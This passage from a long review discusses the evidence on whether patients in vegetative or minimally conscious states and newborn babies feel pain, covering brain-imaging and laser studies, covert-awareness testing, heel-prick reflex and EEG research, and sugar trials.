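Researchers have tried to go beyond observing behaviour by recording patients' brain activity during stimulation. The best-known experiment is reported in *Cortical processing of noxious somatosensory stimuli in the persistent vegetative state* (Laureys et al., 2002). It used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure blood flow, a sign of how active each part of the brain is, in 15 unsedated patients and 15 healthy volunteers. The researchers applied electric pulses to the median nerve, which runs through the wrist. The healthy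 volunteers found the pulses highly unpleasant or painful.

In every patient, the pulses increased activity in the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex, even though the brain's resting metabolism was only 40% of normal. Activity did not increase in any patient's secondary somatosensory cortex, insula, posterior parietal cortex or anterior cingulate cortex. In healthy people, activity in the primary area rises and falls in step with activity in the parietal, premotor and prefrontal areas, among others, but in these patients it no longer did. Laureys and colleagues concluded that the response in the primary cortex was isolated from the regions that would normally process it further.

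Boly, Faymonville and colleagues (2008), in *Perception of pain in the minimally conscious state with PET activation*, used the same set-up to compare five minimally conscious patients with 15 healthy people and the 15 vegetative patients from the earlier experiment. In the minimally conscious patients, the pulses activated the thalamus, the primary somatosensory cortex, the secondary somatosensory cortex or neighbouring insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, and frontal and parietal areas. All these cortical areas responded more strongly than in the vegetative patients, and activity in the primary somatosensory cortex was still correlated with activity in frontal and parietal regions.

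Boly and colleagues found no region that responded significantly less in the minimally conscious patients than in healthy people, but with only five patients they could easily have missed a difference. The activated area was about a third as large in the patients, at 1,471 of the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain, compared with 4,395 in the healthy group. Boly and colleagues took the near-normal pattern of responding regions as possible evidence that such patients can perceive pain, and argued that these patients need painkillers.

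According to the clinical notes, none of the 15 vegetative patients withdrew normally from a noxious stimulus. The most-cited scans of the vegetative state are therefore of people whose best response was posturing or no movement at all. Of the five minimally conscious patients, two withdrew, three postured and none localised the stimulus. This limits how far the results apply to patients who withdraw, because their brains might resemble those of either group.

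Other scans have found wider activity in vegetative patients. *Activation of a residual cortical network during painful stimulation* describes seven people whose brains had lacked oxygen and who had been vegetative for an average of 1.6 years. Electrical stimulation activated their primary somatosensory cortex, secondary somatosensory area, the back of the insula, and the cingulate cortex. The results are group averages, so they do not show that every patient's cortex responded this way.

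Markl, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, examined patients individually using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They studied 30 vegetative patients without traumatic injuries and 15 healthy people. Each person received a shock to the left index finger every second for a minute, then rested for a minute, and repeated this cycle three times in total. The healthy group rated the shocks at 3.9 out of 10 on average.

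Sixteen of the 30 patients (53%) showed activity in at least one of the regions that the researchers had chosen in advance. In nine, the activity included the anterior cingulate cortex or the front of the insula, which the researchers linked to the affective side of pain. Sixteen is a generous count because four of these patients responded only in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Markl and colleagues included the cerebellum in the sensory response, although they acknowledged that it does not belong to the "pain matrix". The other 12 patients responded in the cortex.

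The results for individual patients also contradict the assumption that patients who move better in response to pain have a better-preserved brain response to it. Only three of the ten patients who withdrew from a noxious stimulus showed activity in any region, compared with 13 of the 16 who postured or did not move. The researchers could not examine the other four on the movement scale, and none of them responded in the scanner. Markl and colleagues report the same pattern as a negative correlation between the movement score and the number of active regions. The pattern may be due to chance in a small sample, but it does not support the idea that withdrawal shows the cortex is processing the stimulus.

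In *Evaluation of pressure-induced pain in patients with disorders of consciousness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used near-infrared spectroscopy, a bedside method that shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. They pressed on the fingernails and toenails of 15 patients, increasing the force until the patient visibly reacted or the pressure reached a safety limit. Blood oxygen did not change significantly in any region, but activity in the primary somatosensory, motor and prefrontal areas became much more closely synchronised during the pressure.

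Zhang and colleagues interpret the synchrony as a sign that the brain was processing pain. But a change in blood pressure or a movement could also make signals from several regions rise and fall together, and the study had no healthy group for comparison. The researchers also analysed vegetative and minimally conscious patients together. Two of the seven patients they labelled vegetative had a movement score of 3, which indicates localisation, so they should have been in the minimally conscious group.

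### Laser pulses

*Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* explains that shocks to a nerve excite the fibres that carry touch and vibration as well as those that carry nociceptive signals, so activity in the primary somatosensory cortex might be a response to the tingling. A laser pulse is a purer test of nociception. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the cortex's response, known as a laser-evoked potential, which in healthy people includes a negative wave followed by a positive one.

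De Tommaso and colleagues compared responses to laser pulses and harmless stimuli in five vegetative patients, four minimally conscious patients and 11 healthy people. According to the review *Pain Perception in Disorder of Consciousness*, all the vegetative patients responded to the laser, but their responses to the harmless stimuli were preserved to varying degrees. An earlier study by the same group also found laser responses in every patient, although the brain waves came later than normal.

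In *Cortical Responsiveness to Nociceptive Stimuli in Patients with Chronic Disorders of Consciousness*, Naro, Russo and colleagues (2015) recorded 38 patients' cortical responses to signals carried by two kinds of nociceptive fibre, the faster Aδ fibres and the slower C fibres. Nearly all the patients had both responses, but they were later and smaller in vegetative patients than in minimally conscious ones. Some vegetative patients responded only through the C fibres, so a test of the Aδ fibres alone would have suggested that their cortex received no nociceptive signal.

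Researchers disagree about what these waves measure. De Tommaso (2016), in *Response*, discusses a study of 13 vegetative and 10 minimally conscious patients in which the delay in the waves correlated with clinical features, particularly scores on the recovery scale. *Response* notes that this led to a quite different interpretation from that of de Tommaso's own group. If the delay grows as patients become less responsive, it could help doctors judge how badly the brain is working. That would not show that the waves track pain, since a damaged brain might delay every kind of signal.

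The review *Toward Improving Diagnostic Strategies in Chronic Disorders of Consciousness* states that researchers have "totally abandoned" the idea that vegetative patients feel no pain, partly because of laser studies. A few lines later, it cautions that the size and timing of the brain waves evoked by laser pulses cannot show unequivocally whether these patients perceive pain. The caution is better supported than the claim, because healthy sleepers' brains also respond to laser pulses, often without the sleeper waking.

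### What a cortical response can and cannot establish

A patient's cortex can respond to a noxious stimulus without the patient feeling pain, as happens in people born unable to feel pain. Laureys, Boly and Markl all compared stimulation with rest, so their comparisons cannot separate a response to pain from a response to any sudden, strong sensation.

A missing brain response is also weak evidence that a patient feels nothing. In the experiment by Markl and colleagues, six of the 15 healthy people showed no significant activity in the anterior cingulate cortex or the front of the insula, including the two who rated the shocks most painful, at 7 and 6 out of 10. Markl and colleagues suggest that age may explain the missing activity, since these six were on average 18 years older than the rest.

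Scanning a damaged brain adds further difficulties. Researchers align each patient's scan with a standard brain, which is hard when the cortex has shrunk. A weak response may not reach statistical significance, and a patient's alertness may change between the bedside examination and the scan.

Even a perfect scan would not settle the theoretical dispute. Laureys and colleagues found midbrain activity in all 15 patients. That activity might indicate pain if Merker's theory is right, but only arousal if pain requires widespread activity in the cortex.

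### Covert awareness

Scans can provide stronger evidence when researchers ask the patient to do something. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 353 adults at six centres. Researchers asked patients, for example, to imagine playing tennis or to open and close a hand, and looked for a matching change in fMRI or in the brain's electrical activity, recorded by EEG. Staff who did not know the scan results also examined each patient with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised within seven days.

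Of 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) had brain activity showing that they were following commands. They had to understand the instruction, remember it and keep following it for minutes, which a reflex cannot do, so they were probably conscious. Nobody tested whether they felt pain, but someone who can understand a request and keep imagining a movement would very likely feel a noxious stimulus if the signal still reached the brain.

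Of another 112 patients who followed commands or showed more advanced abilities at the bedside, the tests detected command-following in only 43 (38%). Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tests may require more memory and concentration than responding to a single request from a doctor. They had also designed the analysis to avoid false positives, which meant missing some genuine responses. Patients who had both fMRI and EEG were more likely to pass at least one test, and the two often gave different results for the same patient.

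The percentage of patients with covert awareness varied from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients. Those with covert awareness tended to be younger and more often had a traumatic injury. The study did not use a random sample of unresponsive patients, since many had survived for months or years and had reached one of the few hospitals that can do this kind of testing.

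### An example: 100 patients who only withdraw

Adults are diagnosed as being in a vegetative state if they open their eyes, their best response to a noxious stimulus is to pull the limb away, and they show no sign of awareness elsewhere on the scale. The figures from Bodien and colleagues give several estimates of how many in 100 such adults have covert awareness.

| Patients in the study by Bodien and colleagues | Followed commands in brain activity | Number per 100 |
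|---|---|---|
| All who showed no response to commands at the bedside | 60 of 241 | 25 |
| Those in a coma or vegetative state | 28 of 140 | 20 |
| Those with a traumatic injury | 39 of 108 | 36 |
| Those whose brains lacked oxygen, mostly after cardiac arrest | 4 of 45 | 9 |

People usually quote the first row, but it includes 101 minimally conscious patients who did things that these 100 do not, such as following an object with their eyes. The second row is a closer match and gives an estimate of about 20 of the 100. With a sample of 140, the true figure could be anywhere from about 13 to 27 from sampling error alone.

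The figure of 20 applies only if the 100 patients resemble the 140 in age, cause of injury and time since injury. If all 100 had suffered a cardiac arrest, the last row suggests a number nearer 9. If all had traumatic injuries, the third row suggests a higher number. Both rows also include minimally conscious patients, so their rates are probably a little high for this group. Bodien and colleagues don't give separate results for people who withdraw, so we also have to assume that they are as likely to have covert awareness as people who posture or do not move.

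The tests detected 38.4% of patients who obeyed commands at the bedside. If they detect covertly aware patients at the same rate and never give a false positive, 20 positive results would imply about 52 aware patients (20 ÷ 0.384). If they instead wrongly identified 5% of unaware patients as aware, the estimate would fall to about 45. Nobody knows whether the tests miss the two groups equally often, so these higher estimates only illustrate how much the answer depends on the error rate.

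We can't tell from these numbers how many patients feel pain. The 20 or so who pass the tests probably can. The other 80 include people the tests missed, and perhaps some who can still feel but could never pass because they have lost language. A newborn would also fail, because it couldn't follow a request to imagine playing tennis. Among the 100 patients, withdrawal looks the same in those who are almost certainly conscious and those who may have no experience at all.

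### What might these patients feel?

For many years, the official position was that patients in a vegetative state cannot feel pain. Markl and colleagues, citing the Multi-Society Task Force's 1994 report, explain that this followed from the definition, because the vegetative state is a state without subjective experience and pain is a subjective experience. They point out that doctors could use this reasoning to justify minor surgery without an anaesthetic, or rely on it in decisions about ending life.

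The argument is valid but doesn't help with any particular patient, because a doctor can observe that someone does not respond but not that they have no experience. If "vegetative state" means "no behavioural sign of awareness", a patient in one might still feel pain. If it means "no experience", doctors can't be sure that anyone they examine is in one. Michael McQuillen had made a similar point about unconscious patients in 1991, writing that "you cannot know that he doesn't" feel pain.

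Many clinicians did not accept the official view. Markl and colleagues describe a European survey of 2,059 doctors and other health workers, in which 56% of the doctors and 68% of the others thought that vegetative patients can feel pain. Pistoia and colleagues report that the figures for minimally conscious patients were 96% and 97%. The survey is evidence that the people treating these patients disagreed about whether they feel pain, but these clinicians had no better access to the patients' experiences than anyone else.

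Wade and Hanrahan go further and think that pain is probable in patients who show pain behaviour. They reason that signals from the skin still reach the brain, and that the brainstem and midbrain networks that process these signals evolved early and keep working unless the damage is severe. Painkillers may also reduce the patients' reactions to noxious stimuli. They interpret the reactions as responses to an unpleasant state that lasts about as long as the reactions.

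They also try to describe what such an experience would lack. Without much working cortex, patients would not analyse what was happening to them. Without language, they could not think of themselves as people to whom something bad was happening, and with severely impaired memory they would neither remember the pain afterwards nor dread it beforehand. The vegetative patients studied by Sangare and colleagues showed almost no anticipation, which fits this description but would also be expected if the patients felt nothing.

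Wade and Hanrahan's argument is weakest in its step from behaviour to feeling. They classify grimacing and groaning as automatic behaviours that neither depend on consciousness nor provide evidence of it, so it is hard to see how these behaviours can make an unpleasant experience probable. The age and resilience of the brainstem networks explain why nociception survives a severe injury, but not why anyone should feel it. A drug that weakens nociceptive signals could reduce a grimace whether or not the patient was in pain. Without something like Merker's theory, on which a working upper brainstem is enough for feeling, the argument shows only that pain is possible.

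Wade and Hanrahan's description of pain without meaning or memory also does not fit everyone with the diagnosis. A patient with covert awareness can understand and remember an instruction, so might also understand that a nurse is about to change a painful dressing, and dread it. If about 20 of the 100 patients in the example are covertly aware, assuming that all 100 live only in the moment would underestimate what some of them suffer. Wade and Hanrahan do recognise that a patient may be in pain without showing it.

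Contrada and colleagues are more cautious about inferring pain from any of these signs. In their 2026 position paper, they write that nociceptive processing, autonomic reactions such as a faster heartbeat, and conscious pain "should not be conflated", though studies and bedside assessments often do so. On their account, an early laser response shows that the signal reached the cortex. A later or more widespread response makes conscious pain more plausible, but even combined activity in the insula, cingulate, frontal and parietal areas does not prove it.

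They also propose that doctors judge how likely a patient is to feel pain by how much capacity the patient retains for activity that links large networks across the brain, and not by the size of the reaction to a noxious stimulus. In their view, conscious pain arises only when nociceptive signals become part of such activity. A patient with strong reflexes and little communication between distant brain regions would be less likely to feel pain than a patient who barely moves but follows commands in a scanner.

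The distinction between nociception and pain holds whichever theory of consciousness is right, but the method of estimating probabilities works only if feeling depends on large-scale integration. Suppose a patient grimaces when a doctor presses on the patient's nail, the scan shows activity only in the midbrain, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex, and the patient fails the test for covert awareness. Contrada and colleagues would consider pain possible but not especially likely, while Wade and Hanrahan would think it probable. Both groups would keep noxious procedures to a minimum and treat the patient as someone who might be in pain.

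## Newborns: reflex, crying and brain response to a heel prick

Newborns can't follow instructions, so researchers can't test them for covert awareness. Instead, they record how the body and brain respond to a noxious stimulus, usually a heel prick, because many babies need one anyway. They can measure leg muscle activity, facial expression, heart rate and brain activity during a single prick. These measures often don't match. For example, the leg muscles stay active longest in the youngest babies, whose brain responses to a prick and to a touch are hardest to tell apart.

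### What researchers record

The nurse holds a spring-loaded blade against the baby's heel. For the sham prick, which comes first, researchers usually turn the device 90 degrees so that the baby feels the pressure and hears the click without being cut. Nobody squeezes the foot for blood until about 30 seconds after the real prick, so that the recordings show the response to the cut alone.

Electrodes on the back of each thigh record the withdrawal reflex in the biceps femoris, a hamstring muscle that bends the knee. Researchers measure the reflex's size, how long it lasts and how soon it peaks.

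A camera films the face for 30 seconds. Observers who don't know whether the prick was real then time three expressions: a bulging brow, squeezed eyes and a deepened fold between the nose and mouth. Researchers also compare the peak heart rate in the 15 seconds after the prick with the average in the 15 seconds before it. Nurses and researchers often combine facial expressions, heart rate and blood oxygen into a single score, the Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP).

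An EEG electrode on the crown of the head records the brain's response. In full-term babies, the signal dips and then peaks 300 to 700 milliseconds after a prick, but not after a touch. This response ends within a second, while the leg may stay tense for several seconds and most grimaces come later still.

EEG mainly picks up activity in the cortex. *Multi-modal pain measurements in infants* describes behaviour and heart rate as indirect measures of pain, because structures below the cortex produce them. Calling them indirect assumes that felt pain depends on the cortex. If Merker is right that the upper brainstem can support feeling, a grimace may be no less direct a sign of pain than an EEG response.

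Babies often show one response to a heel prick without another. Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues studied 56 babies aged 36 to 42 weeks in *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* (2017). Of those with usable recordings, 67% had the brain wave, 89% had a change in heart rate or blood oxygen, and 51% grimaced. By the PIPP score, 63% were in mild pain or none.

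### The reflex in preterm babies

A newborn's withdrawal reflex is much less precise than an adult's. Cornelissen, Fabrizi and colleagues (2013), in *Postnatal Temporal, Spatial and Modality Tuning of Nociceptive Cutaneous Flexion Reflexes*, recorded it in babies less than two weeks old. A single heel prick kept the hamstring active for at least two to four seconds. In adults, the same muscle's response to a strong shock to a nerve in the skin ends within about 120 milliseconds.

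The response was larger overall in the 19 preterm babies than in the 20 full-term babies, mainly because it lasted longer. But individual babies varied a great deal, and one second after the prick, age accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in muscle activity.

Preterm babies also pull away from a lighter touch than full-term babies do. Cornelissen and colleagues pressed fine hairs, each calibrated to a known force, against the soles of 11 babies until the leg pulled away. The typical threshold was 1.23 grams in preterm babies and 2.1 grams in full-term ones, both harmless forces.

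The sham prick made 5 of 17 preterm and 8 of 20 full-term babies withdraw. The full-term babies reacted much more weakly to it than to the real prick. In the five preterm babies, the researchers could not distinguish the two responses. Five babies are too few to show that the responses were equal, but the result does show that a preterm baby can kick vigorously when nothing has damaged the skin.

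The reflex is also poorly directed. In both age groups, a heel prick made the hamstring contract as strongly in the other leg as in the pricked one, whereas adults normally bend only the hurt leg. Newborn rats are more likely to flick the tail towards a noxious stimulus than away from it. The cortical response may be imprecise too, since *Widespread nociceptive maps in the human neonatal somatosensory cortex* reports that a heel prick activates the area for the hand as well as the heel.

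Repeated touch makes the reflex stronger. Cornelissen and colleagues poked babies' feet 12 times in two minutes with a hair slightly stiffer than the one just stiff enough to trigger the reflex. Afterwards, the threshold hair produced a larger response than before. In adults, this kind of sensitisation requires repeated noxious stimulation. Preterm babies may also fail to get used to pricks. According to Neuroscience News' *The Painful Truth*, when babies needed a second prick 3 to 18 minutes after the first, those born preterm did not adapt as full-term babies did.

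Findings in newborn rats may explain the sensitivity to touch. Their touch fibres have unusually strong connections with cells in the dorsal horn. Glycine, a chemical messenger that quietens those cells in adults, strengthens their response to touch during the first two weeks of life. Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity is useful because the spinal cord needs signals from the skin to organise its circuits. Rats deprived of normal touch signals early in life do not develop well-directed reflexes.

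### As the reflex shrinks, the brain response grows

Hartley, Moultrie and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Balance of Spinal Cord Excitability and Nociceptive Brain Activity*, recorded leg reflexes and brain activity together in 40 Oxford babies aged 28 to 42 weeks. The reflex lasted about 0.3 seconds less with each additional week of age, or roughly four seconds less over the whole age range. It also became smaller and peaked sooner.

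The brain response changed in the opposite direction. None of the seven youngest babies with usable recordings, all under 32 weeks, had a brain wave specific to the prick. Of the 29 older babies, 19 had one, and among them the wave grew larger with age. These trends remained after the researchers adjusted for time since birth, the number of painful procedures and any past infection.

To compare the two changes in each baby, Hartley and colleagues calculated:

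balance = (brain response ÷ largest brain response in any baby) − (reflex duration ÷ longest reflex in any baby)

A score of −1 means the longest reflex with no distinct brain response, and 1 means the largest brain response with no reflex. A baby with half the largest brain response and a quarter of the longest reflex would score 0.25. The average score rose by about 0.05 a week.

Hartley and colleagues propose that the brain increasingly restrains the spinal cord as it matures. In young rats, signals from the brainstem mostly excite the cord's nociceptive circuits. Inhibition develops over the first few weeks, and from the fourth week the brain can dampen the withdrawal reflex. When researchers cut a rat's spinal cord soon after birth, the rat grows up with exaggerated, disorganised reflexes, so the cord's development seems to depend on the brain.

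This explanation is plausible, but the recordings in babies do not test it. The balance score combines a measure that grows with age and one that shrinks, so it would rise even if the brain had no influence on the leg. The spinal cord's own circuits are also changing, and maturing glycine signalling could shorten the reflex without any influence from the brain.

The timing in rats also matches only partly. Cornelissen and colleagues equate a rat's first week with the human period from 24 weeks of gestation to full term. On that scale, much of the inhibition from the brain would develop after full-term birth, too late to explain all the change that Hartley and colleagues saw.

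Later work suggests that the reflex's duration changes more with age than its initial strength does. In *Premature infants display discriminable behavioral, physiological, and brain responses*, van der Vaart, Hartley and colleagues (2021) found no significant change in the size of the reflex between 28 and 40 weeks when they measured only the first second after the prick. The whole response still appeared to last longer in the younger babies. A nurse who sees only the first jerk may therefore notice little difference between a preterm and a full-term baby.

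In *Developing translational tools for measuring pain in neonates*, Cobo Andrade (2022) found that full-term babies with inflammation had more excitable spinal cords and were more sensitive to a heel prick, although their PIPP scores were no different. A strong withdrawal reflex may therefore be a sign of infection as well as immaturity.

### Weak and strong stimuli in full-term babies

A heel prick has one strength, so it can't show whether a baby's responses grow with the intensity of a stimulus. The Oxford group had already tested this in a study of 30 full-term babies, pressing a blunt pin against the heels of 12 of them. They used forces of 32, 64 and 128 millinewtons, the strongest equivalent to a weight of about 13 grams, and repeated each about ten times. The pin does not break the skin, but adults describe it as sharp or pricking.

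Both the reflex and the brain response grew with the force of the poke. The leg moved visibly after 33% of the weakest pokes, 48% of the middle ones and 73% of the strongest. Only the strongest pokes clearly activated the other leg. Some of the other babies received a real heel prick, which produced a larger brain response than any of the pokes.

The reflex and the brain response had a correlation of 0.53, so one measure accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other (0.53 squared). A full-term baby with a large reflex is therefore more likely to have a large brain response, but the reflex does not predict the brain response accurately.

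This positive correlation is compatible with the opposite trends in the 2016 study because the two results come from different comparisons. Pressing harder on the heel sends a stronger signal to both the spinal cord and the brain, so both respond more. Between 30 and 40 weeks, a baby's nervous system itself changes, which can weaken the reflex while strengthening the brain response.

The PIPP score did not change significantly even at the strongest force. It averaged 2.8 before the pokes, 3.9 after the first and 3.7 after the last. The Oxford group took this to mean that the score misses weak noxious stimuli, and also saw it as a reason to think they could repeat the pokes without distressing the babies. Both may be true, but the first assumes that the pokes hurt, which the brain wave can't establish.

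Other recordings also show that a baby's brain can respond to a heel prick when the face does not. Moultrie, Poorun and colleagues (2012), in *Characterising the early development of human pain processing and behaviour*, reported that 9 of 22 babies showed no facial response to a heel prick. Their average brain and muscle activity did not differ significantly from that of the babies who did respond, although a study this small could easily miss a difference. Facial expression is still related to brain activity, as Bucsea, Rupawala and colleagues (2022) found in *Clinical thresholds in pain-related facial activity*, where stronger and weaker grimaces went with different patterns of early activity in the cortex.

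### When a prick becomes distinct from a touch

At about 35 weeks, the brain's usual response to a heel prick changes in kind as well as size. Fabrizi, Slater and colleagues compared heel pricks with light taps from a tendon hammer in 41 babies aged 28 to 45 weeks (*A Shift in Sensory Processing that Enables the Developing Human Brain*, 2011). In younger babies, both stimuli often set off a delta brush, a burst of fast ripples on top of a slow wave. Delta brushes also occur spontaneously and after sounds or flashes of light. Older babies more often had an early wave after either stimulus and a separate, later wave only after the prick.

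| Response, as a share of 30 recordings in each group | Preterm | Full-term |
|---|---|---|
| Prick-specific wave after a heel prick | 33% | 63% |
| Delta brush after a heel prick | 57% | 13% |
| Delta brush after a touch | 27% | 10% |
| Delta brush with no stimulus | 13% | 10% |

Stimulus-specific waves became more common than bursts at 35 to 36 weeks for pricks and at 36 to 37 weeks for touch, but the researchers could not show that these ages differed. A third of the preterm recordings already contained the prick-specific wave, so the change is gradual and no single age separates babies who have the response from those who don't.

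Preterm babies had delta brushes about twice as often after a prick as after a touch. Fabrizi and colleagues attribute this to the prick's greater intensity, since many kinds of stimulus cause these bursts. On that reading, the brain responds to the strength of the prick but not yet specifically to its being noxious.

The experiment showed when scalp recordings begin to differ between the two stimuli, which is a narrower finding than the title's phrase "touch from pain" suggests. A preterm brain might process the stimuli differently in a way that a few scalp electrodes can't detect. A distinct wave in a full-term baby shows that the brain distinguishes the stimuli, but not that one of them hurts.

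Van der Vaart and colleagues later found a distinct response at a younger age. They combined recordings of more than 140 babies from Oxford and London, and found that from about 30 weeks a wave appeared after a prick but not after a sham. The wave was a single dip 400 to 500 milliseconds after the prick. It faded as the babies approached full term, while the more familiar later peak emerged from about 33 weeks. Fabrizi and colleagues had looked for the waves they saw in full-term babies, so they could have missed one that exists only in preterm babies.

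Van der Vaart and colleagues also trained a computer program to tell real heel pricks from sham ones using the combined responses of the brain, leg, heart and face. It was right 76% to 84% of the time across three sets of recordings, compared with 50% for guessing. Among babies of 28 to 31 weeks, it was right 78% or 79% of the time, but there were so few of them that the true figure could be below 60%.

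This is good evidence that even very preterm babies respond differently to a prick and a sham. It is weaker evidence that their cortex does, because the most useful measures included heart rate and the leg reflex. The program could have told the two apart largely from brainstem and spinal cord responses.

Facial expressions become specific to the heel prick at a similar age. For *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation* (2018), Green, Hartley and colleagues filmed 105 babies, of whom 69% grimaced after the real prick and 24% after the sham. Below 32 weeks, they found no clear difference between the two rates. From 33 weeks, babies were more likely to grimace after the real prick.

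Green and colleagues could also classify the brain response in 42 of these babies. Of the 23 with mature responses, 17 grimaced at the real prick but not at the sham, compared with 7 of the other 19. Babies with mature brain responses also tend to be older, so the facial and brain responses might simply mature over the same weeks. The result therefore does not show that the brain response causes the selective grimace.

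### Stress

Jones and colleagues tested whether a stressful environment changes a baby's response to a heel prick. They measured the stress hormone cortisol in saliva, and the small variations in heart rate that tend to shrink under stress. The prick did not significantly change either measure, so the researchers treated both as signs of background stress.

Babies with more signs of stress had larger brain responses. Cortisol accounted for 17% of the variation in the brain wave, and heart rate variability for 18%. Because the two overlap, together they accounted for 27%. Neither measure was significantly related to how much the babies grimaced.

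Stress also seemed to weaken the link between grimacing and the brain response. Their correlation was 0.60 among the 14 babies with low cortisol and 0.14 among the 14 with high cortisol. With so few babies, the first figure could plausibly be as low as 0.10 and the second as high as 0.62, so the difference may be due to chance. The association between stress and a larger brain response is better supported, but it does not prove that stress caused the increase.

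In adults, stress usually makes pain worse. If it does the same in newborns, the most stressed babies may suffer more without looking any different to the nurse. But Jones and colleagues warn that the size of the brain wave does not measure how much pain a baby feels. Stress might enlarge the wave without changing the experience.

### Sugar

Nurses often put sugar solution on a baby's tongue before a heel prick. In 2010, researchers at University College Hospital in London reported a trial testing whether this reduces activity in the brain and spinal cord. They randomly assigned 59 newborns to receive half a millilitre of sugar solution or sterile water two minutes before the prick. Neither the staff nor the parents knew which each baby had received.

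Sugar lowered the average PIPP score to 5.8, compared with 8.5 with water. Seven of the 20 babies given sugar showed no change in facial expression, compared with none of the 24 given water. But the brain response was no smaller, averaging 0.10 with sugar and 0.08 with water on a scale that measures how closely the recording matches the usual wave. The size and timing of the leg reflex did not differ significantly either.

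The London researchers concluded that sugar might not be an effective painkiller and that doctors should not interpret the lower scores as pain relief. Similarly, in an earlier experiment described in *Nociception and the neonatal brain*, sugar reduced crying and heart rate after a heel prick but did not significantly change blood volume in the brain, another sign of brain activity.

The review *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling* (Lord, Harding and colleagues, 2026) reports that sugar lowers the PIPP score by an average of 1.74 points 30 seconds after a heel prick, and concludes that sugar effectively reduces pain. The evidence that it lowers the score is strong, since thousands of babies have taken part in trials. But more trials can't show that a lower score means less pain if the score is their only measure of pain.

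*Improving the treatment of infant pain* argues that measures of the brain and spinal cord seem to be more sensitive than facial expression. If so, the London result is hard to explain by recordings too crude to pick up a real reduction in pain. But the trial was small, and the uncertainty around both averages was large enough to hide a moderate reduction in the brain wave.

Sugar might also relieve pain without changing either recording. The brain wave covers less than the first second after the prick, and sugar could act on the distress that follows. The unchanged reflex does not rule out pain relief, since mental arithmetic eased adults' pain without weakening their reflex. Alternatively, a sweet taste may calm a baby or occupy its mouth, which would change its expression without reducing the pain.

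Cobo Andrade found the reverse pattern in a pilot study of vaccinations, where paracetamol reduced the brain response but not the PIPP score. Whether paracetamol or sugar seems the better treatment therefore depends on whether the brain response or the PIPP score is the better measure of pain. The recordings can't show which treatment is better, because babies can't say which one helped.

### What a strong reflex indicates

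Suppose a baby of 29 weeks tenses both legs for several seconds after a heel prick, while a baby of 40 weeks relaxes sooner. The longer response shows that a signal from the younger baby's skin reached the spinal cord and that the cord can work the muscles. It does not show that the younger baby is in more pain, because an immature cord would respond for longer to the same prick. It also does not show that the stimulus was noxious, since a touch can sometimes cause the same response.

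Comparing responses within one age group is safer than comparing them across ages. In full-term babies, a stronger reflex usually means a stronger stimulus and tends to go with a larger brain response, so it is reasonable evidence of nociception. Nobody has shown that this holds in the youngest babies, who often lack the brain wave used in the comparison.

A preterm baby's immature reflex is not evidence that the baby feels less. In newborn animals, cells in the dorsal horn respond to noxious stimuli for longer than in adults. If some of those cells send signals to the brain, a spinal cord with weak inhibition might send it more nociceptive signals than a mature one.

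Green and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a baby who reacts the same way to a prick and a touch. The baby may find both unpleasant, so even routine handling could call for comfort or pain relief. Or a baby who can't yet distinguish them may not consciously feel pain at all, which would give doctors less reason to risk the side effects of painkillers. Recordings from electrodes on the leg can't show which interpretation is right.

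## Newborns: whether the brain can support felt pain

Researchers have also examined the brain regions that respond to pain in adults, because recordings from a baby's leg can't show whether a heel prick hurts. By full term, most of these regions respond to a noxious stimulus, and many of the connections between them are at least as strong as an adult's. Before about 34 weeks, the connections are fewer and weaker. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because some think pain requires the cortex, others think the brainstem is enough, and a few have argued that pain requires an understanding no newborn has.

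### The order in which connections form

Nociceptive signals can reach the thalamus well before they can reach the cortex. Dominsky and Solt (2026) report in *Fetal Pain* that synapses form in the dorsal horn at 13 to 16 weeks and that the spinothalamic tract appears at about 15 weeks. Fibres from the thalamus then grow upwards but at first stop in the subplate, a temporary layer of nerve cells beneath the developing cortex. The subplate is active from about 20 weeks. The fibres begin to enter the cortex at 23 or 24 weeks.

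Researchers give different dates for when the thalamus and cortex connect, partly because fibres can arrive before they carry signals. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, date the synapses that carry sensory signals to the last days of the second trimester, at about 27 weeks. According to Dominsky and Solt, the brain's electrical responses to stimulation become steadily clearer between 26 and 30 weeks.

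Connections between cortical areas mature later still, starting with the sensory areas and ending with the prefrontal cortex. Myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up nerve signals, follows a similar order. Jones and colleagues, in their 2025 study of pain networks, note that it matures from about 36 weeks in the pathways for sensation and movement, from about five weeks after the full-term date in the fibres that serve emotion, and from about ten weeks after that date in the frontal fibres. Some long-distance fibres continue to develop for up to two decades.

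Theories of pain differ on what it requires, so they imply different ages at which pain becomes possible. If pain requires well-established signalling from thalamus to cortex, a baby born at 27 weeks may be too young to feel a heel prick but could feel one a few weeks later. If the upper brainstem is enough, the baby may already feel it. If pain requires concepts that children learn after birth, neither this baby nor a full-term one feels pain.

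### Brain scans during a noxious stimulus

Goksan and colleagues (2015), in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, scanned ten full-term babies less than a week old and ten adults while poking one foot with a blunt pin. The adults described the pokes as pricking or sharp. To avoid damaging the babies' skin, the researchers used a maximum force of 128 millinewtons on them, compared with 512 on the adults.

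The pokes activated 20 brain regions in the adults and 18 of them in the babies, including the thalamus, the primary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The two regions active only in the adults were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area on the underside of the frontal lobe that helps people judge how good or bad an outcome will be. The front of the insula was also inactive in the babies, although other parts of it responded.

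Goksan and colleagues concluded that the babies' experience of pain was probably similar to an adult's, because brain regions that handle both the sensory and emotional sides of pain were active. They thought babies might lack some of the unpleasant qualities that adults feel, because the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex did not respond. They also pointed to rat pups, which do not show learned avoidance in fear experiments until ten days after birth, when the amygdala becomes more active.

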